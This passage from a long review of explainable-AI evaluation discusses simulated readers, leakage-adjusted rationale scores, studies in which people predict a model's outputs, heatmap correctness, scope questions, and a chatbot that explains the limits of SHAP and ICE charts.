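| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Is the training data corrupted? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

SHAP and LIME are each better for one of the two questions, so neither is more informative in general. Comparing the agent with people also helps show whether a failure comes from the explanation or from how people interpret it. On the first question, SHAP gave the agent little more than it had without an explanation, so better presentation would probably not have helped people much. LIME contained nearly everything needed, yet people averaged 69%. Many of them learned to use it and others did not, which suggests a problem of interpretation that training might solve. The agent reached 93% with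 LIME after only four examples.

An agent's accuracy is a lower limit on how informative an explanation is, since a better algorithm might extract more. It also does not predict people's accuracy, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people. They recommend using the procedure to decide which explanations to test in a user study. However, the procedure can screen out useful explanations. Guo and colleagues point out that a general statement of the AI's accuracy, identical for every case, contains little information about any single case but may prompt people to rely on their own knowledge. An agent without such knowledge gains nothing from the statement.

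### Rationales that give away the answer

Written rationales pose a special problem for tests with simulated users because they can state the model's answer. If a test hides the output, a rationale that ends with "so the answer is exhaustion" would score as highly informative, since any reader could predict from it that the model answered "exhaustion". But real users normally see the output already and want to know how the model reached it.

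Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tries to correct for this. The simulated reader is T5, a language model that the researchers train to predict another model's answers. For each question they record whether T5 is right with the rationale and whether it is right without it, and subtract. They then check whether T5 can predict the answer from the rationale alone, without the question. If it can, the rationale leaks. The score is the average gain among leaking rationales and the average gain among the others, with equal weight:

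LAS = ½ (gain when leaking + gain when not leaking)

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak and raise the reader's accuracy by 40 points, while the other ten lower it by 20. The plain average is a gain of 34 points, but LAS is only 10. Similarly, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, rationales from one of the paper's models let T5 predict 94% of that model's answers, but the model's LAS was −16 because the rationales that did not leak tended to mislead. Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as a fault in itself. They estimate that about 85% of the human-written rationales in one dataset leak, and 97% in another. When they asked online workers to rate rationales, giving away the answer was the best predictor of a high rating.

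The adjustment is incomplete. A rationale that merely restates the answer still helps T5 whenever it would have guessed wrong from the question, and this gain counts in the leaking group. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, therefore compare each rationale with an empty one. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the empty rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one reader on empty rationales and another on empty rationales followed by real ones, and compute

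REV = log p(answer | empty and real rationale) − log p(answer | empty rationale)

If the real rationale raises the reader's probability for the answer from 0.70 to 0.95, REV is about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). A rationale that only repeats the empty one leaves the probability at 0.70 and scores zero, and one that supports a different answer scores below zero. In the researchers' tests, empty rationales scored high on LAS but not on REV. REV can also be positive for a wrong answer if the rationale gives new reasons for it, so it measures support for an answer, not its correctness.

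The empty rationale used as the baseline already contains the answer, so a perfect reader would give that answer a probability of 1, and no rationale could score above zero. A positive REV is therefore possible only because the reader is imperfect. The underlying theory allows for this by defining information as what a specified family of models can extract. *RORA* (2024), a later method for scoring written rationales, uses the same definition. The scores are relative to a chosen machine reader, and a person might extract more or less from a rationale.

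### A language model in place of an auditor

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to a task in which a language model makes the decisions. They trained one small text generator on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor sees a prompt and one generator's output, and has to decide which generator wrote it. The explanations come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Qwen3-14B, an open language model, wrote a short description of each feature after reading texts that activated it. The same model then acted as the auditor and was given descriptions of the one to five most important features.

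The theoretic value rose up to three features and then levelled off. With three, an ideal reader needed almost nothing besides the explanation. Qwen's accuracy improved far less:

| Features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker extracted too little of the available information, and they suggest training as a remedy. The gains kept growing after the information levelled off, so features that were redundant for an ideal reader may still have helped an imperfect one.

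The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The ideal reader has labelled cases showing how often each group of explanations goes with each generator, so it can exploit a feature even if its description is meaningless. Qwen had no labelled cases, and it was asked whether the generator was "toxic/harmful", but its answers were scored according to the training data. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing background or an ambiguous question rather than misreading. Since no people took part, the experiment can't show how well a human auditor would do.

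### When a language model can stand in for a person

Using a model in place of human readers is partly a practical choice. To check T5 against human readers, three LAS researchers took the reader's role on 600 examples. This required 1,800 responses and covered less than 1% of the data. Their judgements about which rationales leaked agreed fairly well with T5's (a rank correlation of 0.53). Results from the trained agents of Chen, Johnson and colleagues also support simulation, although these agents were not language models. Large differences between explanations in tests with the agents also appeared in tests with people.

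Agreement was much weaker for individual rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.29 between a rationale's effect on T5 and its effect on the human readers. Only 50 of the 159 rationales that helped T5 also helped the person, and only 23 of the 85 that misled T5 also misled the person. Hase and colleagues also found that people were better at predicting human answers and models at predicting model answers, by about 13 points on average. This is a particular worry for the audit task, because the same model wrote and read the descriptions. T5 is far weaker than current language models, so these figures may underestimate how closely a newer model would match people. But a stronger model could also differ from people by understanding explanations that most of them misread.

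A language model can reasonably stand in for people to test whether an explanation contains usable information, as long as the model can't get the answer from another source. If the model succeeds with the explanation and fails without it, the explanation contains the information. If it fails with the explanation, the explanation may lack the information or the model may have misread it. Before using a model to compare explanation methods, researchers should check that it ranks a few of them as people do on the same task. Estimating how many people will draw a particular false conclusion requires stronger evidence, because the model must make the same mistakes as people. The comparison with T5 gives little reason to assume that it does. These conditions don't apply when the intended user is a language model, as in an automated audit, because the test then involves the actual user.

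## Experiments in which people predict what the model will do

Researchers can test what people understand from an explanation by having them use it. In forward simulation, participants see a case and predict the model's output without seeing it. Their score is the share of predictions that match the model's output, even if the model is wrong. For example, a participant who correctly predicts that the model will reject a reliable borrower gets the point.

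In counterfactual simulation, participants see a case, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then reason about what the model would do if the case were different. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed having participants edit the case themselves until the output changes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed participants an edited case and asked them to predict the model's new output, because this is easier to run on many cases. An example is asking the loan applicant whether a second loan would raise her score.

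In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 online participants to predict a model's output and to edit inputs so that the output changed. The explanations were either feature weights or a small decision tree. People did worse at editing. On wine-quality data, they changed the output in 44% of attempts after learning from weights and 27% after learning from trees, while prediction accuracy ranged from 64% to 75%. These scores are not directly comparable, because guessing gets 50% on a prediction question with two answers and editing has no such baseline. The explanations also described a simpler stand-in model that agreed with the real one on 90% of the cases used, so some failures were due to the explanations rather than the participants. A participant could read the tree perfectly, move a feature just past the threshold it showed, and fail because the real model's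 threshold was elsewhere.

### Hiding the output

A prediction test is pointless if participants can see the model's output, and removing the label is often not enough because the explanation can also reveal the output. A LIME explanation usually includes a predicted probability. SHAP attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so participants can calculate that difference from the bars.

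In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), students thought aloud while predicting a model's classifications, and everyone who saw signed bars ended up summing them or comparing the largest ones. The researchers then fitted models of several reasoning strategies to the choices of 335 online participants. Setting aside the 14% who seemed to answer at random, summing was the best fit for everyone who had signed bars on screen. Without the bars, it was the best fit for only 32% to 65%, depending on the dataset, and the others relied on the values of a few features. Summing shows that people can read the format, but not that they know why the model gave a feature a long bar or what it would do with the next case.

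One remedy is to show explanations during training and remove them for the test. This measures what people learned about the model, but it also tests their memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reduced the problem by letting participants look back at training examples. Memory can affect which explanation format scores higher. In the wine task of *Rules or Weights?*, people predicted 75% of outputs correctly with a decision tree on screen, but only 64% without it. Those who had learned from weights did about as well either way. Counterfactual questions avoid the need for memory. The explanation can stay on screen because it concerns the original case, whose output participants already know.

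Participants can also predict a model's outputs well without learning anything about the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, a person who knows the true answers can ignore every explanation, always guess that the model will be right, and predict 90% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases on which the model was right half the time. They also required a prediction for every case, because letting people skip cases would favour explanations that apply to only a few.

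### Early results

Hase and Bansal tested how well 32 students with some background in computer science or statistics could predict the outputs of two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. The five explanation types were LIME, short rules, similar example cases, step-by-step edits leading to a different output, and a combination of all four.

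The two clearest effects were an 11-percentage-point gain in accuracy from LIME on the income data and a gain of almost 10 points from similar cases on counterfactual questions. The combination had no clear effect. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed useful improvements. The two gains are also uncertain, because they came from 20 overlapping comparisons, of which one would be expected to pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. Colin and colleagues add that everyone saw the cases first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for some of the gains.

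One of the failed items shows that an explanation may not cover the case participants have to predict. The model rated this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The short rule gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The edited review began "A teary film" and changed two more words. Participants had to predict whether the model would still rate it positive, which it did not. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave them no basis for predicting either way. Across all explanation types, 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

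Colin and colleagues ran larger experiments, with 1,150 online workers and six methods that highlight parts of an image. Participants saw five images with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice. Some trained with one method's heatmaps, some with no heatmaps, and some with heatmaps that had nothing to do with the model. The researchers scored each method by its "utility":

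utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

Heatmaps helped most clearly with a model that told huskies from wolves by the background. After the last round of training, people shown heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84% of the model's outputs, against 63% for people shown none. Averaged over the rounds, Grad-CAM's utility score was 1.34. Three other methods helped modestly with a model that classified leaves. No method helped with a model that often confused two species of fox. In two of the three tasks, people shown unrelated heatmaps did slightly worse than people shown none.

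Colin and colleagues computed deletion scores, a measure of faithfulness, for every method and found no clear link with utility. In the husky and leaf tasks, some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. The researchers suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that the model relies on the background is enough to predict how it will treat a husky in snow, but knowing that it relies on a fox's ears is enough only if one also knows which ear shape goes with which species. In support of this, the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task. That comparison rests on three tasks that differ in many other ways, but if the explanation is right, the heatmaps failed in the fox task because they left out information people needed, and training people to read them would not have helped.

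The lack of a link between faithfulness and usefulness is harder to interpret because the methods also differed in appearance. Some heatmaps are smooth patches and others are scattered dots. In the husky task, the visually simplest heatmaps were the most useful. If the simpler methods are also less faithful, visual complexity could hurt users' performance and make faithfulness look useless or even harmful. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, had the same difficulty when they compared three methods. The best method differed depending on whether it was judged by users' opinions, users' performance or computed scores, and such a comparison cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness. Isolating it requires heatmaps that look alike and differ only in faithfulness.

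### Varying only correctness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, made such heatmaps. Each case was a jagged curve of 200 points, made by adding a peak or a valley 30 points wide to a random walk. The simulated AI answered "Class A" if the added feature was a peak and "Class B" if it was a valley. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so without help people could hardly tell which one mattered. Because the AI consisted only of this rule, the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation should highlight.

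In the 100% condition, the heatmap covered the peak or valley that decided the class. In the other conditions, the researchers shifted it left or right so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the feature. Colours, smoothness and added noise stayed the same. The heatmap could remain on screen during the test because it showed only where to look. Participants still had to see whether the curve rose or fell there and learn which class that meant.

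The 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, with feedback after each, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would have been correct half the time. After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
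|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

A study may find no significant difference between two groups because they perform equally well or because the study was too small to detect a difference. Baer and colleagues therefore ran two tests on each comparison. They used one to check whether the less correct heatmaps lowered accuracy at all. They used the other, a non-inferiority test, to check whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more, where 10 points is two extra errors in 20 predictions.

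| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No meaningful difference |

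"Meaningful reduction" means that accuracy fell and that the data could not rule out a fall of 10 points. The fall need not have been that large, and the estimate for 70% against 85% is smaller. The comparison of 85% with 100% neither established a fall nor ruled out one of 10 points. People who saw the slightly inaccurate heatmaps may have given almost three fewer correct answers in 20, or no fewer. This uncertainty is unfortunate because Baer and colleagues think differences of about this size are plausible between real explanation methods.

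They interpret the pattern as a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. A simpler explanation is that accuracy was already near chance. At 70% correctness, people were only 4.4 points above it. A further 10-point drop would have put them below chance, so the non-inferiority test was almost certain to rule it out. Accuracy fell by about the same amount from 100% to 85% correctness as from 85% to 70%, which fits a steady decline to chance just as well as it fits a threshold.

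Participants also differed more than the averages show. With fully correct heatmaps, one cluster of participants scored high and another scored near chance. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which someone guessing would do about 0.6% of the time. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15. The standard deviation of scores there was close to the .112 expected from guessing, so most of these participants had probably learned very little. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

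The cluster of near-chance scores at 100% is evidence that some participants had trouble interpreting the heatmaps. They saw the same kind of heatmap as those who succeeded, and it highlighted the right place every time. Some may have been careless, which is hard to check online, but others seem never to have connected the heatmap with the curve beneath it. Across the whole study, 23 people described only the coloring when asked what the AI used, for example by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas.

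### How much the shifted heatmaps still contained

The experiment can't establish that the 55% heatmaps contained too little information. The true feature in that condition always lay 45% of its width to the left or right of the highlighted region. An ideal reader who knew this would check both places and might do nearly as well as with a correct heatmap. Baer and colleagues did not calculate an ideal reader's score. They note only that the random walk can mask the feature, so even someone applying the rule perfectly might not get every curve right. The shifted heatmaps were certainly less faithful, but how much less informative they were is unknown. Some of the accuracy may have been lost because participants weren't told about the shift.

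Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study also can't show whether the bad ones were useless or harmful. People without heatmaps might have scored .525 too, or they might have done better by examining the whole curve. *CoAX* included a group without explanations. Participants who had trained with attributions, or with a simpler display of each feature's importance, predicted the model better than that group even after the explanations were removed. However, these explanations came from real models, and the researchers did not vary their correctness.

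*CoAX* also gives a reason not to extend the heatmap results to other formats. Signed bars led everyone to the same strategy, but when bars showed only the importance from the same attributions, without a direction, participants' strategies varied and they made different mistakes. Depending on the dataset, the choices of 22% to 35% of participants fitted a strategy that ignored the importance bars, and another 3% to 7% seemed to treat the lengths of the bars as facts about the case.

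The study is also limited because its simulated AI was always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. If a real model relies on a watermark, people who expect it to reason sensibly may find a faithful heatmap harder to learn from. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and the correctness of the explanation separately.

### People's ratings of their own understanding

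Participants' sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although their predictions were barely better than chance.

Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only moderately (.28 to .43 across five questions). In the other groups, most correlations were near zero. This is unsurprising at 70% and 55%, where differences in accuracy were mostly luck and no rating could have correlated with them reliably. The 85% result is more informative because some participants in that group predicted well and others did not, yet most of their ratings were unrelated to their accuracy. With about 50 people in each group, however, a correlation has a margin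 of error of nearly .3, so the difference between the 85% and 100% groups may be due to chance.

Earlier studies found similar results. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. A team that evaluates explanations by asking users whether they understood would be unlikely to discover that they hadn't.

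### Accurate predictions and wrong rules

Predicting an AI's answers well is incomplete evidence of understanding it. Of the 23 people who correctly predicted the AI's answers for at least 80% of the curves with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right rule. Nine named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. Almost none of the 23 can have been guessing, so the other 11 had learned something they did not state as the AI's rule.

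Some participants may have lacked the words for what they saw. Seeing that a curve bulges upward under the colour is easier than describing it, and a participant who wrote about a "trend" could have meant the rise towards a peak. The two people who coded the answers initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. Other participants may have learned to associate a shape with a class without forming any general idea of how the AI decided.

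The opposite mismatch appeared with the 85% heatmaps, where 17 people named the right rule but only 8 of them correctly predicted at least 80% of the curves. Baer and colleagues suspect the coding was somewhat noisy, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. These participants may also have applied the right rule to the wrong part of the curve because the heatmap highlighted it. If so, their predictions understate what they understood about the AI.

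A false belief can also produce perfect predictions if the test cases are too similar. Suppose someone believes that every additional loan raises an applicant's score, when in fact only the first four do. She will correctly rank any two applicants with four loans or fewer, and only a case with five or more will expose her mistake. Evaluators therefore need to list the misreadings they expect and include cases where each would lead to a wrong prediction. Otherwise, accurate predictions show only that people's beliefs match the model's behavior on the cases tested.

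Predicting a model accurately also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Someone can predict that a model will recommend a biopsy without knowing whether the patient needs one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) give this warning in the title of their paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Baer and colleagues accept it but treat prediction as a minimum requirement. They argue that explanations that can't help people predict a simple AI in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This requirement is reasonable for explanations meant to teach people how a model works, but less reasonable for one that helps a doctor notice a shadow on an X-ray, which could improve her diagnosis without making the model easier to predict.

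## Tests and interviews on how people read an explanation

Researchers can learn more about how people read an explanation by asking questions about it than by asking for predictions alone. They cannot tell from a wrong prediction whether the person misread the explanation, forgot it, or had to guess because it did not cover the case. It also helps to include questions that the explanation does not give enough information to answer.

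### Scope questions

An evaluator could ask the loan applicant with the −16 attribution whether her number of loans puts her score above or below the comparison group's average, and whether a second loan would raise her score. She can answer only the first from the attribution. Both questions need the response option "cannot tell from this explanation". Without it, a reader who noticed that the explanation doesn't settle the second question would have to guess, and the evaluator couldn't distinguish her guess from a false belief.

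A test needs both kinds of question, because someone who answers "cannot tell" to everything spots every gap while understanding nothing. One simple summary compares how often people use that response where it is right and where it is wrong:

scope recognition = share of "cannot tell" on unanswerable questions − share of "cannot tell" on answerable questions

The result is 0 for people who use the response indiscriminately and 1 for people who use it perfectly. Asking people how confident they are adds information that neither share contains, because a wrong answer given with 90% confidence is probably a belief the person would act on, while one given with 20% confidence is closer to a guess.

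The evaluator has to decide in advance which questions the explanation answers, and that depends on what readers already know. If an applicant knew that the score was linear and knew the group average, "cannot tell" would be the wrong answer.

### Earlier findings of misreading

Technical training does not prevent misreading. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found widespread misuse among data scientists using SHAP software and a generalised additive model, which makes predictions by adding up one curve per feature. The researchers held six pilot interviews about common problems in data science, observed 11 data scientists trying to uncover such problems with the tools, and then surveyed 197.

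In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied how non-technical users draw on explanations of single cases to form ideas about how a model behaves in general. They gave a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values to 40 people in supervised sessions and to 107 online workers. Participants felt they understood less once the researchers examined their understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how a device works until they have to explain it.

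People can also misjudge information that an explanation does display. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff and colleagues (2022) asked participants to rate how important words in a text had been to a model, with stronger colour marking the more important words. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but they also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and then fell. Ratings were higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, and they shifted with the order in which people saw the texts. The order effect is harder to justify than the higher ratings for emotional words, which are perhaps reasonable because such words often do matter to models that process reviews. The follow-up experiment *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length and order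 on Wikipedia texts, both when the colours showed SHAP values and when they were random.

### Are easy explanations easier to misread?

Xuan and colleagues built their 2023 study around scope questions. They recruited 200 online workers in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted the risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four explanations:

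- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a decision surface, which is a map of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual sentence
- the model itself, either as a logistic regression equation with a table of coefficients or as a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it did not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For example, one counterfactual gave the values of glucose and BMI that would have put a patient at low risk. It settled whether changing BMI alone would have been enough (it would not), but not whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven factors. Every explanation concerned a different disease and patient, so people could not carry knowledge from one to the next.

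For counterfactuals, the paper gives the exact share of people who recognised the unanswerable statement. Its regression coefficients imply the other three values in the last column, which it does not report exactly.

| Explanation | Right on the answerable statement | Recognised the unanswerable one |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
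| Model itself | 50% | about 27% |

With three of the four explanations, people judged fewer than a third of the unanswerable statements correctly, which is worse than choosing at random among the three responses. They did use the "cannot infer" response, choosing it for 1.9 of eight statements on average. Combined with the table, this average implies that they chose it for about 28% of the unanswerable statements and 19% of the answerable ones, which gives a scope recognition of only 0.09.

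Average confidence was only slightly lower on unanswerable statements than on answerable ones (67 versus 72), although accuracy was much lower (28% versus 64%). With feature importance and with the model itself, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" on the unanswerable statement were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". The wording of that response may explain some of this difference, because people who choose it to mean "I don't know" would naturally report low confidence. However, the least confident quarter of participants chose it barely more often than average.

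The paper, whose title calls comprehension a "double-edged sword", concludes that explanations people understand easily are also more likely to mislead them. The evidence for this is thin because it rests on the counterfactual alone. On unanswerable statements, only the counterfactual differed significantly from the baseline, the model itself. People found the model itself the hardest of the four to understand, but they still read too much into it about as often as they did with the two easy explanations.

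Participants who understood more did not misread more. Scores on the unanswerable statements did not differ significantly between those who had done well on the answerable statements and those who had done badly (p = 0.10). More educated participants did better on both kinds of statement.

The best support for the claim comes from comparing the decision surface with the counterfactual. In the decision-tree version of the study, both came with the same unanswerable statement about glucose and BMI, so its wording can't explain why more people overread the surface. But participants also rated the counterfactual as the least detailed of the four explanations. A single sentence may look less complete than a coloured map, so we can't tell from the study whether the surface misled people because it was easy to understand or because it looked complete.

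One item in the answer key is also open to dispute. The statement that blood pressure had the most impact on a patient's prediction was marked as unanswerable from the decision tree. But a reader with the whole tree can work out what the model would predict for any patient, and whether that is enough to judge the statement depends on how "most impact" is defined.

### What nine people inferred from three explanations

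Multiple-choice answers show that people read too much into explanations, but not the reasoning that leads them to do so. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning, for 70 to 90 minutes each. The interviews concerned Alex, an applicant who needed a score of 50 out of 100 for a higher credit limit but received 31 from a neural network. Participants studied a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. For each, they answered four questions using only that explanation and described their reasoning.

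The table shows which questions each explanation could answer and how many of the nine people drew an answer from it anyway.

| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on his score? | Answers it | Does not; 7 took the features in the smallest change to be the most important | Does not; all 9 judged by the steepness or shape of the curves |
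| Did feature X raise or lower his score? | Answers it | Does not; 4 judged by the direction in which the feature had to change | Does not; 6 judged by where he was on the curve |
| Would more of X raise or lower it? | Does not; 4 judged by the sign and size of the attribution | Does not; 1 assumed that the effect would continue in the same direction | Answers it |
| What could he change to reach 50? | Does not; 3 judged by the signs | Answers it | Answers it |

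All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's ICE curves would hold for other applicants. They generally read an explanation correctly when it did contain the answer to a question.

The most common error was to treat a steep ICE curve as a sign of importance. This can be wrong, as in a hypothetical model that computes a score as 10 + 2a + b from two features, a and b. The average applicant has a = 10 and b = 30 and scores 60. Our applicant has a = 10 and b = 10 and scores 40. Her curve for a is twice as steep as her curve for b, but her value of a is average, so its attribution is zero, and b accounts for the full 20-point difference.

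Some of the nine who read importance off the ICE curves may have read the curves correctly but understood the question differently. In ordinary speech, the factor with the biggest impact can mean the one that would move the score most if it changed, and ICE curves contain information about that. The answer key assumes the SHAP meaning, in which a factor's impact is its share of the score's distance from the average.

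The entry for ICE curves in the last row is generous. All nine participants added up the effects of changing several features. This is valid only if the features do not interact, and in a neural network they usually do. In a later experiment, the researchers asked about changing a single feature.

The interview questions may also have encouraged participants to read too much into the explanation, because asking which three features had the biggest impact implies that the explanation contains the answer. Even so, the table lists 34 unsupported inferences out of a possible 63. Xuan and colleagues report that participants rarely concluded that the information was missing, but they don't break down the other 29 cases.

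### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues describe what they saw as a "leaky" abstraction, a term from software engineering. An abstraction in software hides details so that programmers can ignore them, and it leaks when programmers need those details to use it correctly. An ICE curve hides the fact that every other feature was held fixed. Readers can ignore this when asking whether a higher on-time payment rate would help Alex, but not when asking whether that rate mattered more than his debts. The answer to the second question depends on how his values compare with other people's, which the curves leave out.

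Whether an explanation is leaky therefore depends on the question. When a question falls outside the explanation's scope, readers need to know how the explanation was produced to see that it doesn't apply. Most don't know, so they make their own assumption and reason from it. The participant who said that the steepest curve "affected the current result the most" reasoned sensibly from a false assumption about what curves measure.

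Giving participants the missing information did not reliably help. In the second stage of the interviews, they saw all three explanations on a dashboard, which together answered every question. Most kept using their favourite for everything. One participant had ranked the features by the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart roughly agreed, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

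In the third stage, participants picked one explanation and questioned a chatbot about it. A language model interpreted each question and chose a suitable explanation method, which ordinary software then ran on the model being explained, so the chatbot did not make up the numbers. Participants got correct answers but continued to misread the explanations. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had answered the question without mentioning that the original explanation could not answer it.

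These two findings are suggestive at best. The paper reports them through individual examples and does not count how many misreadings persisted. All participants also went through the stages in the same order, so they had already explained their readings to an interviewer twice before they reached the chatbot, which may have made them reluctant to change them.

### Pairing explanations

The dashboard result raises a problem for complementary explanations, which the same group (Xuan and colleagues) had proposed in 2025. In this approach, a designer works out what readers are likely to infer wrongly from one explanation and adds a second that supplies the correct information. For instance, people tend to infer a feature's importance from a counterfactual, so the designer adds an attribution. The second explanation should add something new and repeat little of the first, but share enough context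 for readers to connect the two. It may be broader or narrower than the first.

The paper expresses the trade-off between novelty and overlap as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, and IG is what it adds. The best pair does not have the highest possible IG, because readers struggle to connect two explanations that share nothing. The notation comes from information theory, but the paper has no procedure for calculating these quantities beyond suggesting proxies such as length or number of features. In practice the formula describes a designer's judgement.

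The 2025 paper recommends pairing an attribution with a counterfactual, but it did not test the idea on users. The dashboard in the interviews contained both, and misreadings persisted, but participants had formed them before they saw the dashboard. Nobody has yet tested whether showing a pair from the start would prevent them. One participant also saw a pair that differed in breadth. After the participant had been studying Alex's own attributions, the chatbot showed a chart of importance across all applicants. The participant found the difference between the two rankings "very confusing".

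The paper also argued against the alternative of listing what an explanation leaves out, because such a list would be too long to be useful and readers might not know how to apply it.

### The Explanation Navigator

The group's 2026 system gets around that objection by waiting for the user's question and stating only the limit that matters to it. The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that sits beside an explanation and handles each question in four steps:

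1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the current explanation can answer that, using a written description of the method's purpose, how it works and what it cannot support.
3. If the explanation can't answer, it states why.
4. It then shows an explanation that can, and keeps the original on screen for comparison.

A user who asks which ICE curve matters most would learn why the curves cannot rank the features and then see a SHAP chart. The design follows education research on misconceptions, which found that texts that name a false belief, refute it and offer a correct alternative tend to work better than texts that only present the facts.

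The researchers tested the system with 316 online participants, who saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. Within each group, some received only the explanation and a brief note about what it conveys. Others used a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the rest used the full Navigator. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanation and six could not, and every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation".

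| | Explanation only | States the limit | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On answerable questions about ICE curves, the full Navigator raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points over the explanation alone. (The overall accuracies that the paper reports for SHAP do not match a mix of four answerable and six unanswerable questions, so the separate figures are safer to use.)

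The first column confirms the 2023 result in a new setting. All participants had learned from the introduction that the quiz would test whether the chart gave them enough information, yet most still gave definite answers to questions that could not be answered from it. Random guessing would have scored about 28% on the unanswerable SHAP questions and at least 19% on the ICE ones, so people who saw only the ICE curves did worse than chance.

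Both parts of the system seem to help. Stating the limit added 21 points with SHAP and 18 with ICE, and supplying the missing explanation added another 16 and 26. All four gains were statistically significant. Answering "cannot tell" more often would have lowered participants' scores on the answerable questions, so that alone does not explain the gains. Practice probably does not explain the full version's extra benefit either, because its users spent only about a minute longer with the chatbot than users of the restricted version.

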